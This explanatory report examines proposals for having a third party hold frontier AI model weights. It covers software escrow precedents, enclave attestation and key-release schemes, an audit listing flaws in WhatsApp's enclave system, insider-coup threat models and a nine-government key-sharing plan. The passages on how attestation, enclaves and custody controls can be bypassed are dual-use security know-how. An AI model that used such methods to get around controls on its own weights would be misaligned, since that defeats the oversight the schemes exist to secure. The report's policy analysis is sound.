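# Escrow of frontier AI model weights with a party other than the developer

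## What it means to put model weights in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it, or gives access to it, only once agreed conditions are met. House buyers leave money in escrow until the title passes, and companies that depend on a supplier's software ask the supplier to leave the source code with an agent. Some writers on AI policy have proposed similar arrangements for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A government, a group of governments, a trustee or a neutral company would hold the model, and the laboratory that trained it could use it only under set conditions.

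The custodian would hold the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the full set of weights and suitable hardware can run the model. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, an adversary who had the weights could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competing system.

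The weights of a frontier model make a small file, given how much they cost to train. Developers seldom publish the number of weights, but a model with one trillion, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. Copying it over a link that carries one gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model in a commercial cloud costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. That is well under 0.1% of the training cost.

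Most of the difficulty of holding model weights in custody comes from the fact that they can be copied. A copy works as well as the original, and making one leaves the original in place, so the first holder may never notice. No one can recall the copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke a customer's access, update safeguards, and shut the model down. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy, and the new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on. A custodian may therefore hold only one of several copies.

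### Ownership, custody, authority and use

"Controlling" a model can mean at least four things. Ownership is the legal right in the weights. Custody is physical or technical possession of them. Authority is the power to order others to use the model or to stop using it. The fourth is the practical ability to use it, which requires readable weights, enough chips and people who know how to run the model.

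Ownership of model weights, custody of them and authority over their use often belong to different parties. Meta owns the models whose weights it has published, and its licence forbade military use. Somebody allegedly used them for military purposes anyway, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from this that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public. In June 2026 the United States Commerce Department, which did not have custody of the weights, ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

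A party can also use a model without having custody of its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which a British government institute tested an Anthropic model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read. The institute got its results without seeing the weights. Conversely, a party that stores an encrypted copy of the weights but lacks the key has custody of them but cannot read or use them.

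### How software escrow works

The established precedent is software escrow, which relies on a distinction between source code and object code that does not carry over to AI. Programmers write source code, which people can read and change, and a compiler turns it into object code, which machines run. A customer normally receives only the object code, so if the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer can keep running the program but cannot repair it.

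Escrow fills that gap by having an agent hold a copy of the source code. The supplier is called the depositor and the customer the beneficiary. A guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the standard agreements of NCC, a large British agent. The supplier has 30 days to deposit the code. NCC then tests it and keeps it until a release event occurs, typically the supplier's insolvency or a serious failure to maintain the software. The customer usually pays.

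Testing matters because the beneficiary otherwise does not know what the deposit contains. In the cheapest tests, the agent takes an inventory, scans for viruses and confirms that the files open. The most expensive tests involve compiling the whole program from the deposit to show that it reproduces the product. Each update to the product makes the deposit out of date, so the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) advises customers to require the supplier to keep it current. The firm also notes that release events are often the most contentious point in the negotiation, since suppliers want few of them.

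It is unclear how much these arrangements protect customers. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, noted that agents seldom release anything and asked whether customers needed escrow at all. Suppliers are also reluctant to take part. Pinsent Masons observes that Microsoft would not deposit the code of its mass-market products, and that a supplier is more likely to agree when it has written the software for one customer or earns large fees from it.

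Escrow agents already sell a version of this service for AI. Escode's *What is software escrow* lists "AI escrow" as a product that covers weights, training schemas and the settings needed to rebuild a system. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* describes the usual three parties, with the AI vendor as depositor. Both pages come from companies selling escrow, so they are good evidence that the product is on sale but don't show that any frontier laboratory has bought it. The intended beneficiary is a business that fears losing a supplier.

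### Deposit copy and exclusive custody

In every arrangement of that kind, the supplier keeps its own copy and goes on using it. The agent holds a deposit copy, which sits unused until something goes wrong with the supplier. The deposit protects the beneficiary if the supplier fails or disappears, but it does not restrain a supplier that is still in business. If a laboratory lodged its weights with a trustee and then decided to release the model recklessly, the trustee could not stop it.

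Escrow can restrain a working laboratory only if custody is exclusive, meaning that no usable copy exists outside the custodian's control. The release condition in a deposit agreement determines when the beneficiary may have the weights, while under exclusive custody it determines when the developer may use them at all. The United States tried something similar with the atomic bomb, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put under a civilian commission. Exclusive custody is harder to verify for weights than for bombs, which an inspector can count, because examining the custodian's own file cannot establish that no backup, intermediate training version or engineer's copy survives elsewhere.

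One approach is to make copies of the weights unusable without a key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking," in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model on authorized chips but need a key from an oversight body to deploy it anywhere else. The body would hold the key and could leave the file where it is. A threshold scheme goes further by dividing the key among several holders, who must combine their shares to use it. One limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that locking governs what happens to a model after training but does not limit what a laboratory trains, so other controls are also needed.

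### The dangers escrow is meant to meet

Advocates of custody have different dangers in mind, and the two forms do not serve them equally well.

A deposit copy is best suited to guarding against the loss of a model. A laboratory may go bankrupt, suffer a disaster or delete an old model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, but the promise does not cover what happens after that. *Proof of retention* proposes that laboratories regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold a file matching a registered fingerprint, and calls this strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copy. The proof would reveal a silent deletion but could not restore the weights. It also needs an outside auditor to confirm that the registered file is the model, since a laboratory could otherwise register and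 keep a file of zeros.

A deposit copy raises the risk of theft because it gives thieves a second place to try. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers the narrower case of outside evaluators who test models, and it lists model theft first among seven security risks. Exclusive custody reduces the risk of theft only if the custodian guards the weights better than the laboratory did. Much of the available protection needs no third party. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep weights on isolated networks, each inside one building, and cap the rate at which data can leave. Such a cap slows theft because weight files are large. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to copy out.

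Unsafe release can mean publishing the weights, which is irreversible, or keeping them and selling access to an unsafe model. Only exclusive custody physically prevents publication, because the developer has no copy to publish. A legal order can stop the sale of access without a custodian, as Anthropic's customers found in June, but only if the developer obeys.

That proviso fails in the case that worries people most, in which insiders take the model for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses this case at length. If AI surpasses human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, a few executives or officials with sole access to it could use it to seize power. Forethought recommends security that holds even against a company's senior executives, and recommends that laboratories share their systems' capabilities with several independent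 parties. A passive deposit achieves neither. Exclusive custody could achieve the first if the custodian is independent of the people it guards against. A deposit copy that outsiders had the right to run could go some way towards the second, because insiders would no longer have exclusive access, but that arrangement is closer to sharing than to escrow.

A custodian also has insiders, and Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on identity records in China, reaches a conclusion about escrow that also applies well to model weights. Escrow with the state makes sense when the main danger is private companies, but it concentrates the capability people fear when the main danger is the state itself. Where courts cannot restrain the state's custodian, the paper advises against deploying escrow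 at all.

### Why weights are awkward to hold

Source code can stay in a vault for years while customers run the object code. Model weights can't be locked away like this while the model is in use, because the same file is needed to answer every user's query. According to the SL5 standard, work that requires direct access to weights includes training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into the model's inner workings. These activities make up most of a laboratory's work. An exclusive custodian would therefore have to run a data centre around the clock, or control the machines in somebody else's, and every fault on its side would cause an outage for the laboratory's customers.

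Model weights also change over time, as training produces a series of versions and fine-tuning produces more after release. California's law accounts for this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with the original training run, when it measures the computing power behind a model. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues named Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of a frontier model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 the following month, so a trustee whose last deposit was in May would no longer have held the company's latest model. Exclusive custody makes the problem worse because the custodian must take control of each new version as it is created, before anyone can copy it, which in effect requires the custodian to be present during training.

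### Who holds frontier weights in December 2026

Developers hold the weights of their frontier models in data centres that they own or rent. The main qualification is that the government's own military networks are also becoming a place where advanced models run. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, eight AI companies agreed in May to deploy their capabilities on the Department of War's classified networks.

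No published law appears to require a third party to hold a frontier model's weights. California's act comes closest. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The act thus treats insiders as a threat but makes the company responsible for guarding against them. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing and does not mention custody of weights. The detailed framework under the order was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*),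 so outsiders cannot rule out that it includes terms on custody.

Bills before Congress take other approaches. The FRONTIER Act would place oversight in a civilian agency, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as covering transparency, independent audits and security testing.

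Few proposals name an independent trustee to hold a working laboratory's weights, and those that do give little detail. Model locking comes closest, but it describes the custodian only as "a trusted oversight body". *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would create an international organisation that concentrates most frontier computing in a few secure facilities and can restrict access to the models there, so it would be more like a host for developers' models than a trustee. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses escrow by name, but the deposit is money or computing resources that the United States would forfeit if it broke its commitments on AI. The paper raises an objection that applies more strongly to weights, which is that a depositor with powerful AI might take its property back. The custodian could respond by destroying the deposit at the first sign of an attempt,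 but with weights this works only if the custodian has the only copy.

Little has been written on trustees for AI, so most of the evidence has to come from arrangements that governments and companies have tried with other things, such as bombs and encryption keys. Four questions make these arrangements comparable. The first is who holds what, since a custodian may have the thing itself, a copy, or only a key. The second is under what conditions the custodian must give or refuse access. The third is who can change those conditions. Changing a contract takes the agreement of its parties and changing a statute takes the legislature, but a president can rewrite an executive order alone. The fourth is whether the excluded party can do without the custodian. A laboratory shut out of its own weights still has its staff, data and training code, and if it can retrain the model in a few months, the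 custodian can deny it the model for only that long.

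## Running weights on machines the developer does not control

Several developers already let their models run on computers that belong to someone else. The loosest of these deployments rely on a contract, while the strictest use hardware designed to keep the machine's owner from reading what the machine is running. The developer has kept a copy in every case so far, so none of these deployments amounts to exclusive custody, but they show which parts of it engineers know how to build.

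### Cloud hosting on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock lets customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud arm, use models from many developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon sets up a dedicated "model deployment account" for each developer and runs the developer's models inside AWS. The developer cannot enter that account. AWS also promises not to store customers' prompts or the model's answers, pass them to the developer or train models on them.

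The barrier protects customers, who may not want a model's developer to read their documents, but it also prevents the developer from watching for misuse of its model. Some developers make up for this by setting conditions. AWS's *Data retention* explains that certain providers require Amazon to have people review how customers use their models. To use those models, customers must accept a setting that lets Amazon keep prompts and answers for review, which is an exception to the promise about storage. Amazon's staff review the material, and the developer never sees it. Escrow would need the same arrangement on a larger scale, with one party setting a rule about use and the holder of the weights enforcing it.

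The developer gives up little else by using Bedrock, and it continues to train the model and sell it elsewhere. If Amazon shut the account, the developer would lose one sales channel. Amazon runs the machines and is inside the barrier. Presumably, its contract with the developer and its wish to keep its suppliers stop it from copying the weights. A developer that wanted to pull a dangerous model from Bedrock would have to ask Amazon to do it.

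### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI gave up more control in 2025, when it put a copy of a model on a machine it could not reach over the internet. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced the plan that January. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install one of its "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories would share it for work that included nuclear security. OpenAI said it would review the uses selectively and that its staff with security clearances would advise on safety.

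Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Joshua Keating, April 2026) describes OpenAI representatives arriving at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer and that the machine had moved to a classified network. Its announcement does not mention how the weights got there, so the account of the briefcases rests on Vox's reporting alone.

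Once the weights were on Venado, the laboratory decided who could use them. Scientists at first used the system for many kinds of research, but according to Vox, a number of those projects lost access when it moved to the classified network. The laboratory says it had always planned the move. OpenAI cannot monitor traffic or cut off a user from outside, as it can on its own servers, so it needs the laboratory's help or a cleared employee on site to review how the system is used. Neither organisation's announcement mentions a right to take the weights back. Using such a right might be awkward anyway, since Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the tool.

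The laboratory's installation of o3 is the closest existing parallel to a government holding frontier weights. The government has a deposit copy that it may run, while OpenAI kept o3 and sold it to the public throughout. The government's copy was soon outdated, because OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5, before the laboratory announced the installation on 28 August 2025. Each new model would need another delivery to an isolated machine.

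### How an enclave hides weights from its host

As far as public accounts show, only law and contract prevent the host from copying the weights on Bedrock and at Los Alamos. A secure enclave is meant to prevent copying through hardware. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains the mechanism.

The manufacturer, such as AMD or Intel, burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. The host's staff should therefore find only encrypted data in the memory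 they can inspect.

Hiding the memory is of little use if the host can load a program that copies the weights out. Attestation lets a remote party check which software has been loaded. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the list of fingerprints and sends it to the remote party, which compares it with the list it expected. The remote party also supplies a random number that the signed report must contain, so the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

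A fingerprint is informative only to someone who knows what software produced it. Attestation would confirm that a program was running even if that program had a hidden function for sending data elsewhere. Trask and colleagues therefore build their software from public source code, using a process that gives anyone who repeats it an identical file and fingerprint. They also remove ways for data to leave by using an operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login.

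The scheme still requires trust in the chip manufacturer, which keeps its lowest layers of firmware secret and holds the keys behind the certificates. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds unless the company that runs the machine and the company that made the chip collude. It is reasonable for a laboratory and a commercial evaluator to assume they won't. The assumption is weaker when the feared party is a government, which might order both companies to cooperate. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, as are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together run much of the world's cloud computing. A foreign government that accepted an American enclave as neutral custody would be trusting the US government not to interfere with it.

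### The trials of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial was meant to hide Anthropic's weights from the institute and the institute's biology questions from Anthropic, but neither side supplied secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of a public dataset.

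The trial mainly tested how two organisations can agree on a computation when neither may see the other's asset. Each side first supplied a mock version of its asset, in the right format but with invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write test code for an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, then submitted it with policies on the permitted inputs and outputs and how the code could run. Staff on both sides read the code, and could check the enclave's attestation themselves, before signing. The encrypted weights and questions entered the enclave only after both sides had signed. The results went to the researcher, and the enclave shut down and erased its contents. Anthropic could still read the test code, and the researcher could see the model's design but not its weights.

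The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly 27 minutes reaching agreement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives a figure of under two hours for the run alone, but OpenMined's timing is more precise and comes from the people who ran the trial.

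This approach would have to scale up considerably to work for a frontier model. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, and a model with a trillion would be more than 600 times bigger. A model that size would need a cluster of enclaves. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the cluster's chips could leak information about the model, even to an observer who cannot read the messages. They also list other challenges, which include scheduling large jobs across the cluster, hiding the model's design, and simplifying the approval process for people who are not security engineers.

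The second trial used real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 exercise had not achieved its central goal of protecting two organisations' actual confidential assets. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put a Gemini Flash-Lite model into an enclave, where outside evaluators tested it on prompts that Google could not see. The prompts came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

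This trial also made progress on a problem that any custodian would face. Both sides wanted to hide some of their code, and neither wanted to approve code it could not read. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A reviewer can then be fairly confident that the hidden code is harmless without knowing what it does. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

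The second trial leaves an important gap in the evidence about custody because the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the Gemini weights never left Google's machines. The evaluator had to trust Google's hardware with its prompts. In the 2024 trial, the weights ran on someone else's machine, but they were public. No published trial has yet put secret frontier weights into an enclave on hardware owned by a party the developer distrusts, which is the case that matters for escrow.

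### Releasing the key only to attested hardware

In both trials, people decided when to send the assets. A standing service would replace that decision with an automatic check, and a key server would release the decryption key only to machines that pass. NHIMG's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Weights* describes a key system that releases nothing until the hardware provides a cryptographic receipt. With the enclave mechanism above, the sequence would be as follows.

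1. The owner encrypts the weights. The encrypted file can then sit on any drive in any country, because it is useless without the key.
2. The host starts an enclave, which sends the key server a signed report of its software.
3. The key server compares the report with its policy. The policy lists the approved software and the oldest acceptable firmware, and it can add conditions such as a licence that has not expired.
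4. If everything matches, the server sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, so that the host relays the key without being able to read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and answers queries.
6. To revoke access, the server refuses the next request for the key.

Refusing to release the key does not stop an enclave that already has it. A cautious key holder would therefore approve only software that shuts down after a set period, perhaps a day, unless it receives new permission. Revoking permission also cannot stop a host from using weights it has already extracted.

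The sequence works the same way no matter who runs the key server. Commercial vendors usually expect the developer to run it, to protect its model on a customer's machines. In escrow, a custodian would run the server, and the machines being checked could be the developer's own. The custodian would then not need to operate a data centre, which removes much of the burden that continuous use of the weights would otherwise place on it. Coded locks on nuclear warheads similarly leave the weapon with troops and the code with someone else. Several parties could also share the key in a threshold scheme.

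Two limits remain even if the hardware works perfectly. First, attestation can establish which software is running, but not what its users intend to do with it. A policy can require a version of the software that keeps records or refuses certain requests, but someone still has to write those rules and judge whether they work. Second, anyone who can edit the policy can change the conditions of custody within hours, perhaps without the developer or the public noticing. A serious custodian would therefore need rules on who may edit the policy and a record of every change.

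### What enclaves cost and how they fail

Trask and colleagues give the usual low figure for the overhead of running a model in an enclave, below 5%, citing a source from 2023. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in enclaves, reports an overhead of 33% to 38% in tests by the think tank Pour Demain, which used Tinfoil's product to study a model's internal workings. If this means additional running time, a fixed set of machines would do about a quarter less work. The two figures are compatible because inspecting a model's internals involves different work from answering queries. The higher figure matters a great deal for a laboratory, since its researchers inspect models' internals all the time.

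Neither figure comes from a model spread over thousands of chips. The 2026 trial used machines with a single H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a two-terabyte model alone would fill the memory of 25 such chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents a prototype for audits in enclaves, lists the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on model size. Chip makers may have eased that limit since, but there is little public evidence on the overhead at frontier scale.

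The best recent evidence on security comes from an audit of a system built for a very large number of users. Meta uses enclaves with AMD processors and Nvidia chips to run AI features on WhatsApp messages that Meta itself is not supposed to read. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports what the security firm found before the launch: 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

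Several of the flaws in WhatsApp's system would be just as dangerous in an enclave that held weights. The system loaded some configuration files after it had taken the fingerprint, so an insider at Meta could have made it run malicious code while attestation still passed. The fingerprint also left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has, which a dishonest host could have used to add a fake device with access to protected memory. The system relied on the firmware's own report of its security updates. Its attestation reports contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have replayed its report indefinitely from a server anywhere.

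Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in the implementation and that enclaves can work, but that other builders are likely to repeat the same mistakes. This is moderately encouraging for WhatsApp, but a breach is more serious when the enclave holds model weights. Someone who breaks into a messaging enclave may get the messages passing through it until the operator fixes the flaw, whereas someone who breaks into an enclave holding weights can take a copy and keep it permanently.

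Physical attacks are the harder problem. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by inspecting the memory chips. Trail of Bits is less confident, noting that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks and that researchers have recently published such attacks on both AMD's and Intel's systems. *Attestable Audits* also lists memory aliasing, which makes the processor treat two addresses as one. A cloud company that attacked its own machines would risk its reputation and its many customers, but a government or laboratory that wanted the weights badly enough could work on its own machine in private for months. If the host might try to extract the weights, enclaves probably need guards, seals and inspections, and some of the custodian's staff would have to be on site after all.

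### Keeping part of the model back

The owner could avoid relying on the chip by never giving the host the whole model. A large language model passes its data through a long series of layers. The owner could send the host most of these layers and keep a few on its own machines, so that producing each piece of an answer would require sending data to the owner and back. The owner could then end the host's access immediately by no longer responding.

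The delay is a serious drawback because models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token would need its own round trip. If a trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer. The protection also weakens with use. In each exchange, the host sees what went into the missing part and what came back, which is the material it would need to train a replacement. Training a few layers to fit around finished ones should cost far less than training the model from scratch. How much less is uncertain, and that difference would determine whether the method protects the weights for years or only for weeks.

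A custodian could hold the missing part instead of the owner. This would restrain a customer or a foreign host, but not the laboratory that trained the model, because the laboratory had every layer when training ended.

### Proving that a laboratory still has a model

If the concern is that a laboratory will delete an old model, the laboratory can regularly publish proofs that it still has the file, so nobody else needs to hold the weights. The usual tool is a proof of retrievability, which checks samples of the file.

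The laboratory first adds redundant data to the file, so that anyone could rebuild the file from, for example, any 99% of the result. It divides the result into blocks and registers a fingerprint that covers them all. At each check, an unpredictable procedure picks some blocks at random, and the laboratory must respond with something it could compute only if it still had them. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, a check of *k* blocks detects the loss with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% missing and 460 blocks checked, that is 99%. A smaller loss may go undetected, but the redundant data can repair it. Testing a multi-terabyte model requires checking no more blocks than testing a small one. In some versions, the response is a short number that reveals nothing about the blocks.

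Such proofs take little computation and use mature cryptography. An auditor would find it easiest to confirm that the registered file is the real model on the day of release, if the laboratory registered the fingerprint as it put the model into service. Years later, the auditor would depend on the laboratory's internal records.

A laboratory can use this method to prove that it has a file, but no calculation can prove that it has no other copy.

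### Training a model that its maker cannot copy

Exclusive custody requires this second kind of assurance, and no deployment has come close to providing it. A laboratory would have to train a frontier model, improve it and sell access to it without ever having a readable copy. The most direct proposal is model locking, which would leave no readable copy to lose track of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes most of its mechanisms, including locking, from earlier work by Scher and Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It says that not all of them are ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes.

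Training is a harder case than anything in the trials, which ran a finished model with a fixed test. A training run spreads the weights over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and every connection would need encryption that works without slowing the run much or leaking information through its timing. The system also has to save the model at intervals in case of a failure, and each saved version is a complete copy that must stay protected.

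The laboratory's staff also write the software, and in the trials both parties approved every program before it ran on the weights. If each approval took 28 minutes, as it did in 2024, a laboratory that started a hundred new experiments a day would need about 47 hours of meetings daily. The list of approved functions from the 2026 trial might avoid this, because researchers could write any program that used only those functions without asking each time. But the custodian would have to ensure that no combination of the functions could leak the weights through the results, and researchers need many results. Pour Demain's design, as Tinfoil describes it, allows a defined set of measurements on a model's internals, such as recording its activations (the intermediate values it computes), without handing over the weights. The design is intended for outside auditors, and it is not known whether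 a laboratory's own researchers could do their work with such limited access.

The laboratory could also copy the model's abilities without breaking the protections on the weights. Anyone who can query a model freely can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The imitation is usually weaker, but a laboratory with the original training code, the data and unlimited queries would be in the best position to produce a good one. To prevent this, the custodian would have to monitor how the laboratory used its other chips, a much larger job than storing the weights.

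Serving a model under a custodian's key looks much closer to being practical than training one that way. WhatsApp already uses enclaves to process private messages for a mass audience, and the remaining problems of scale look like engineering problems, with physical attack as the main exception. A custodian that started with serving would still have only the laboratory's word that it had deleted the copies it made before the custodian's key was in place.

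## Dividing the decryption key among nine governments

A custodian that had controlled a model since the first day of training would not have to rely on a laboratory's assurances about old copies. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an international project that would train its own models, with nine governments sharing control of the weights. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He presents the note as work in progress, expects many details to be wrong and does not plan to develop it further. But he specifies the members, their votes and how the weights would be locked, which most proposals on this scale leave vague.

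The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, another essential supplier, to make China more likely to join later. Members would pay for the project and agree to stop training frontier models outside it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. Half of its computing would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries.

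MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had built AGI, and he proposes two safeguards. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and, "if technically feasible", require two thirds of the founding members to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

### The satellite organisation behind the plan

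MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on how much each country used the network. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States could block them but could not make them alone. COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up, managed the system for the first 15 years. The network covered every continent by 1969. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat became a private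 company in 2001.

Intelsat is a good precedent for the plan's voting rules but not much of one for dividing the decryption key. The allies used their votes to check American power, but an American company operated the satellites.

### Who could decrypt and who could decide

The two-thirds rule would require six of the nine governments to decrypt the weights, so the United States would need five partners. The Five Eyes countries would be one government short of six. Any four founders could prevent decryption by refusing, so the four chip-supplying countries could block it together. The United States would have no veto, because any six of the other eight governments could decrypt the weights.

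Votes on the project's board would instead be weighted by equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Since the other members would hold at most 48%, no major decision could pass without American support.

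The table below assumes that all equity carries votes and that the eight smaller founders divide their 15% equally.

| Governments acting together | Share of votes | Could decrypt the weights? | Could pass a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | No | No |
| The United States and five other founders | About 61% | Yes | Only with about 5% more from other countries |
| The eight other founders | 15% | Yes | No |
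| All nine founders | 67% | Yes | Yes |

The two rules can conflict. Six small founders with about 11% of the votes could decrypt a model after the United States vetoed its deployment. They would break the project's rules, but the encryption would not stop them.

MacAskill also does not specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all equity or of the equity that carries votes, which matters because companies could buy equity but could not vote. If only voting equity counts and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. The same would be true on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. In both cases, only the separate requirement that six founders agree would stop the United States from making major decisions alone.

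The draft treaty in the plan's appendix does not include that requirement, the divided key or the kill switches. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two thirds of the votes by equity, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could change the terms alone. These may be oversights in an unfinished text, but a government that signed the treaty as drafted would get none of the main protections against an American takeover that MacAskill describes in the plan.

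### How to divide a key

MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing "or a similar method" for the encryption in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine governments with a six-member rule would need 126 locks and 56 keys each.

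Shamir used school geometry instead of padlocks. It takes two points to determine a straight line, because many lines pass through any single point.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 17 counts as 0 and 22 counts as 5. Whoever divides the secret, known as the dealer, picks a random slope, in this case 5, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Each holder receives the value at a different point:

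- f(1) = 7 + 5 = 12
- f(2) = 7 + 10 = 17, which counts as 0
- f(3) = 7 + 15 = 22, which counts as 5

The first and third holders can recover the secret without the second. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7. Modulo 17, −7 is equivalent to 10, because −7 + 17 = 10. This change covers two steps, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, f(0) = 12 − 5 = 7.

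The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret from the number 12. It fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 5, but also a secret of 3 with a slope of 9, or a secret of 16 with a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely.

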